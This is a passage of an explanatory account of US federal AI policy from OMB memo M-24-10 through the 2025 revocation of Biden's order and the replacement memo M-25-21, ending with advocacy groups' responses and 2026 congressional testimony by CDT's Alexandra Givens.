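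Several of its allies commented on the day. In The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *OMB Guidance Is Major Milestone in Advancing Equitable, Civil Rights Informed Future* (2024), Maya Wiley welcomed the guidance for putting the Blueprint's principles into practice across agencies. EPIC's *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* (2024) was also favourable, but said the impact would depend on how agencies carried out the guidance.

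Faiza Patel, who directs the Brennan Center for Justice's work on liberty and national security, criticised the waivers in the centre's *Federal Government Announces New Rules on Artificial Intelligence; Brennan Center Reacts* (2024), saying agencies had "too much leeway to opt out of the safeguards". Agencies had to report waivers to OMB but did not need outside approval. Patel wanted exemptions only in truly exceptional circumstances, with OMB reviewing and challenging each decision.

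OMB responded with more transparency, requiring chief AI officers to confirm every year that each waiver was still valid and to publish a summary with the reasons. The ACLU considered this an important improvement. It makes bad waivers easier to spot, but CDT had asked OMB to make them harder to grant, which this does not do. Chief AI officers are also an awkward choice to decide when the safeguards are too much of an impediment, because OMB gave them the job of promoting AI within their agencies and advocating its benefits to the public.

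The memorandum put binding limits on federal police, which the order had not done directly. The rights list included face recognition, crime forecasting, gunshot detection and licence plate readers, so the FBI would have to apply the minimum practices to them or obtain a waiver. The ACLU complained that agencies could keep "sensitive law enforcement" information from the public, and that the rules did not cover state agencies even when they received federal money. OMB defended the secrecy by pointing to existing limits on releasing such information. EPIC had asked for outright bans on uses such as emotion recognition, but OMB preferred to let agencies use AI whenever they could manage the risks.

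The memorandum did not cover national security systems, and it exempted intelligence agencies from the minimum practices. Some commenters feared that an agency could escape the rules by giving a police or immigration system a minor national security purpose. OMB replied that federal law limits which systems qualify, and that agencies do not make the designation lightly. It also noted that Biden had expressly excluded these systems from the guidance and reserved them for a separate national security memorandum. The ACLU and the Brennan Center were therefore objecting on this point to the president's order, which OMB could hardly overrule.

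## The revocation of the order in January 2025 and what followed

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He revoked it along with many others in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and gave his reasons for the list as a whole. He said Biden had embedded "inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" in every agency and that diversity programmes had corrupted federal institutions. The Republican Party had been more specific about AI in its 2024 platform, promising to repeal the order on the grounds that it stifled innovation, according to MeriTalk, a federal technology news site.

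Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and told his advisers to write an action plan within 180 days and to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "dominance" in AI, as far as the law allowed. OMB had 60 days to revise M-24-10 and its companion M-24-18, an autumn 2024 memorandum on buying AI.

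In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Trump called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". That description is hard to reconcile with the order's text, because Biden had mostly instructed federal agencies, and companies could still release models without permission.

### What stayed in force

The revocation changed little at first. As the Council on Foreign Relations explained in *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, agencies had essentially finished the tasks Biden had set them. Any real change would therefore come from the review of their work. The developers' reporting duty was probably the main exception, because Biden had meant it to continue and it depended on his order.

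M-24-10 stayed in force for another ten weeks. OMB could not simply withdraw it, because laws passed in 2020 and 2022 required such guidance. Trump also left in place two orders from Biden's last weeks, on data centres and cybersecurity, as the law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025).

### Givens's statement, and Trump's first-term orders

In a statement to MeriTalk, Givens said agencies had invested significant time in guidance to help various sectors adopt AI while respecting people's rights and safety. She said this work matched bipartisan interest in Congress and was "largely in line" with the priorities Trump had set in his first term. With or without the order, she said, it was in everyone's interest to keep adopting AI in "smart, responsible ways" and to keep America a leader in AI governance.

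Givens seems to have been trying to save the work agencies had done under the order, which was still possible. In her statement, she did not directly object to the repeal or ask Trump to reinstate the order, though MeriTalk presented the statement as criticism of the repeal.

One of the two laws on agencies' AI dates from Trump's first term and the other from Biden's, so her point about Congress is easy to support. The comparison with Trump's own priorities needs more care.

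Trump had signed two AI orders in his first term. Executive Order 13859, of February 2019, was mainly about keeping the United States ahead in AI, though he also wanted federal AI to protect civil liberties and privacy. Executive Order 13960, of December 2020, is much closer to M-24-10. In it, Trump set nine principles for agencies' own AI, including that it be accurate, regularly monitored, transparent and accountable. He told agencies to look for uses whose benefits "significantly outweigh the risks". He also told them to publish the inventories of use cases that CDT later wanted OMB to improve. Neither he nor Biden ever rescinded that order, as Friedler and Selbst (2025) point out in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*.

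Other parts of Biden's programme had no such precedent. Neither of Trump's first-term orders required developers to report their safety tests to the government. His nine principles did not mention equity, although his explanation of one of them covered civil rights. The principles also left agencies to decide for themselves what to do before putting a system into use. M-24-10 set the first binding government-wide safeguards, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025).

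Givens was right about inventories and the general aim of trustworthy government AI. But Trump's side complained mostly about burdens on AI companies and about "social agendas", and the two presidents' orders had little in common on those subjects.

### The coalition letter of March 2025

While OMB was revising M-24-10, the ACLU (2025) and 12 other groups wrote to its new director, Russell Vought, on 6 March. They asked him to keep the inventories and other transparency rules, and the minimum practices for rights- and safety-impacting AI. CDT did not sign, although it had worked with the ACLU, EPIC and the Leadership Conference on the joint summary of January 2024. But the signatories used one of Givens's January arguments, that Trump himself had begun this work.

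They also argued that federal law required both sets of provisions. They were plainly right about the inventories, because the 2022 law requires each agency to "prepare and maintain" one. Their case for the minimum practices was weaker. In the 2020 law, Congress told OMB to identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory impact, and OMB could arguably have done that by issuing advice, without making agencies switch off systems that fell short.

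They also quoted a 2020 OMB memorandum on transparency and discrimination as a precedent, but it was less useful than it looked because OMB describes it as guidance on AI used outside the federal government.

The signatories argued on constitutional grounds that people should be told when AI had counted against them, because the government may not take away someone's liberty or property without notice and a chance to contest the decision. They also argued that buying AI that harms people wastes taxpayers' money because it does not work properly, a point that might appeal to a cost-cutting administration.

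### What OMB kept and what it dropped

OMB issued M-25-21, the replacement for M-24-10, on 3 April 2025. Lynne Parker of the White House science office said it would remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". The new memo was about 9,700 words, a third shorter than M-24-10, but OMB kept most of the structure.

| Subject | M-24-10 | M-25-21 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact | Merged |
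| Testing and impact assessment before use | Required | Required | Kept |
| AI that does not meet the practices | Agency must stop using it | Agency must stop using it | Kept |
| Waivers | Two grounds; public summary | Same two grounds; public summary | Kept |
| Deciding that a listed use is not risky after all | Chief AI officer tells OMB within 30 days | Chief AI officer tells OMB on request | Loosened |
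| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate | Kept |
| Notice to people after an adverse decision | Required | No requirement | Dropped |
| Opting out | Where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible | Mostly dropped |
| Comparing results across demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | No specific requirement | Dropped |

Friedler and Selbst find the continuity more striking than the changes. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to M-24-10, so she has some stake in its legacy, but the structure of the two texts supports her view. Their explanation is that any government with thousands of AI systems needs a document that connects broad principles to daily practice, and that rewriting it from scratch would be a lot of work.

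A cancer screening tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs illustrates the losses. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) praised the tool, which helps find lung nodules. Diagnosis is still on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, so the department must test such a tool, assess its impact and monitor it. But M-25-21 does not specifically require the department to check whether the tool works as well for Black veterans as for white ones. The department also does not have to tell a patient that AI contributed to a decision against him. The patient can still appeal, when appropriate, but he has less reason to if he does not know AI was involved.

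OMB also removed the words "equity" and "bias". Under M-24-10, agencies had to reduce disparities that led to harmful bias, whether or not the bias was illegal. They must now look for effects that may violate civil rights law and apply "appropriate mitigations". Friedler and Selbst think OMB probably meant to weaken the protection, though they concede that some of these cuts could be mere tidying.

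Later in April, Trump narrowed it further with Executive Order 14281. He rejected disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its results even if nobody intended them. Most of the examples in the Blueprint that Givens had praised in 2022 involved this kind of unintended discrimination.

OMB also changed the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, dropping election systems, a range of uses in education, and the copying of someone's likeness or voice without consent. It also dropped the monitoring of public housing tenants, whose inclusion in M-24-10 had been one of CDT's few clear successes. The full text in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, mentions only access to public housing. Tenant monitoring could still meet the general definition of high-impact AI, but an agency would have to decide that for itself.

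CDT arguably gained on one point. Under M-24-10, agencies were expected to compare AI with the alternatives only where they could not quantify the benefit. Every impact assessment must now weigh the expected benefit against "existing agency processes". This requirement is still narrower than CDT's request, because an agency need not consider alternatives it has not tried, such as hiring more staff.

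OMB also exempted pilot programmes of limited scale and duration if the chief AI officer certifies them. Agencies need to apply the minimum practices to pilots only "where practicable". The exemption's effect depends on how long a pilot can last, and OMB set no maximum.

### How CDT responded

Quinn Anex-Ries, a senior policy analyst, responded for CDT in Washington Technology's *Industry awaits how OMB AI guidance on paper will be implemented* (2025). Anex-Ries said the new memorandum kept the core requirements "on paper", including heightened safeguards for high-risk systems. Anex-Ries was encouraged that the White House took the risks seriously, but said it remained to be seen how faithfully agencies would follow the rules.

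The doubt was mainly about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team. Anex-Ries told MeriTalk that recent reporting suggested DOGE's use of AI might not comply with many of the transparency and risk requirements, and that the "true test" would be whether OMB made every agency comply, including DOGE.

This worry was fair, because agencies largely enforce these rules on themselves. The White House had also said that chief AI officers, who still decide on waivers, should be "change agents and AI advocates" instead of overseeing layers of bureaucracy.

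In the remarks these outlets quoted, Anex-Ries did not mention the loss of notice and opt-outs. Cody Venzke of the ACLU came closer to doing so, promising to push for stronger guardrails "where protections have been scaled back".

Givens had argued in 2023 that federal purchasing could improve the AI that private employers buy. Opinions differed on how much of that effect would survive. In *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, Ellen Goodman argued that Biden had used federal demand to shape a market for trustworthy AI, and she expected Trump's officials to abandon that approach. Brookings was more hopeful, because suppliers rarely keep separate standards for public and private customers. OMB's new purchasing memo, M-25-22, requires contracts for high-impact AI to ensure compliance with the minimum practices. But those practices now require less scrutiny of discrimination, so a supplier's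 compliance gives less assurance to an employer worried about a biased hiring tool.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) was harsher about what came next. In July 2025 the White House published its AI action plan, and Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that called for ideologically neutral language models. In its newsletter *CDT's Spotlight on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), CDT accused him of hypocrisy for demanding neutrality while trying to police the models' output. CDT also questioned whether anyone could define or measure neutrality in practice.

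### The rules in 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact AI followed the minimum practices. M-25-21 was still in force in January 2026, and there is no sign that OMB has replaced it since. Three weeks before the deadline, Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, still described implementation as a challenge. She cited a Pew survey in which 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not.

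It is easier to find out how much AI agencies use than how safely they use it. Agencies reported 757 use cases in 2023, and Friedler and Selbst count more than two thousand in the 2024 inventory. Some of that growth may come from fuller reporting. For 2024, agencies also had to describe the risks of their systems and what they had done about them, but in 2025 it was unclear whether OMB would keep requiring this. Each agency must publish a summary of every waiver or state that it has none. There seems to be no published government-wide total, so it is hard to judge whether waivers are as rare as CDT wanted.

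Givens returned to the federal rules on 14 January 2026, when she testified to the House Committee on Education and Workforce. She held up part of M-25-21 as a model and did not ask Congress to bring back Biden's order. She said OMB required agencies to consult the public about their AI and use the feedback, and that schools should have to do the same with parents and their communities. The federal rule is a little weaker than she suggested, since agencies need to offer a way to give feedback only "where appropriate".

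She also returned to federal grants, which OMB had declined to cover in M-24-10. In July 2025, the Department of Education had published principles saying that AI in schools should be educator-led, transparent and protective of data. Givens wanted the government to apply those principles, and OMB's, when it awards money for AI in education. This was a narrower version of CDT's 2023 request, and it used the Trump administration's own guidance as the standard.

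In January 2025 she had praised agencies for the time they had put into guidance. In her testimony a year later, she listed documents that had become unavailable on agencies' websites during 2025. Two were from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, on how using hiring software can violate disability and civil rights law. Another was the Labor Department's principles on AI and workers' well-being, which OMB had cited in 2024. The National Labor Relations Board had rescinded a memorandum on employers who use automated management to interfere with union organising.

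The underlying laws had not changed, but employers had lost official advice on how to follow them. Givens also worried about enforcement. The Department of Education had cut so many staff that it tried to rehire some of the civil rights lawyers it had laid off.

She wanted legislation for private employers, including independent audits before and during use, and explanations for workers when a decision goes against them. She cited New York City's law on hiring software as a warning. Companies there have wide discretion over whether the law applies to them, and researchers who checked 391 employers found that only 5% had provided a bias audit and 3% a notice to applicants. She also urged Congress not to stop states from regulating AI, and called the proposed moratorium on state laws "ill-advised". Congress had by then rejected the moratorium twice.
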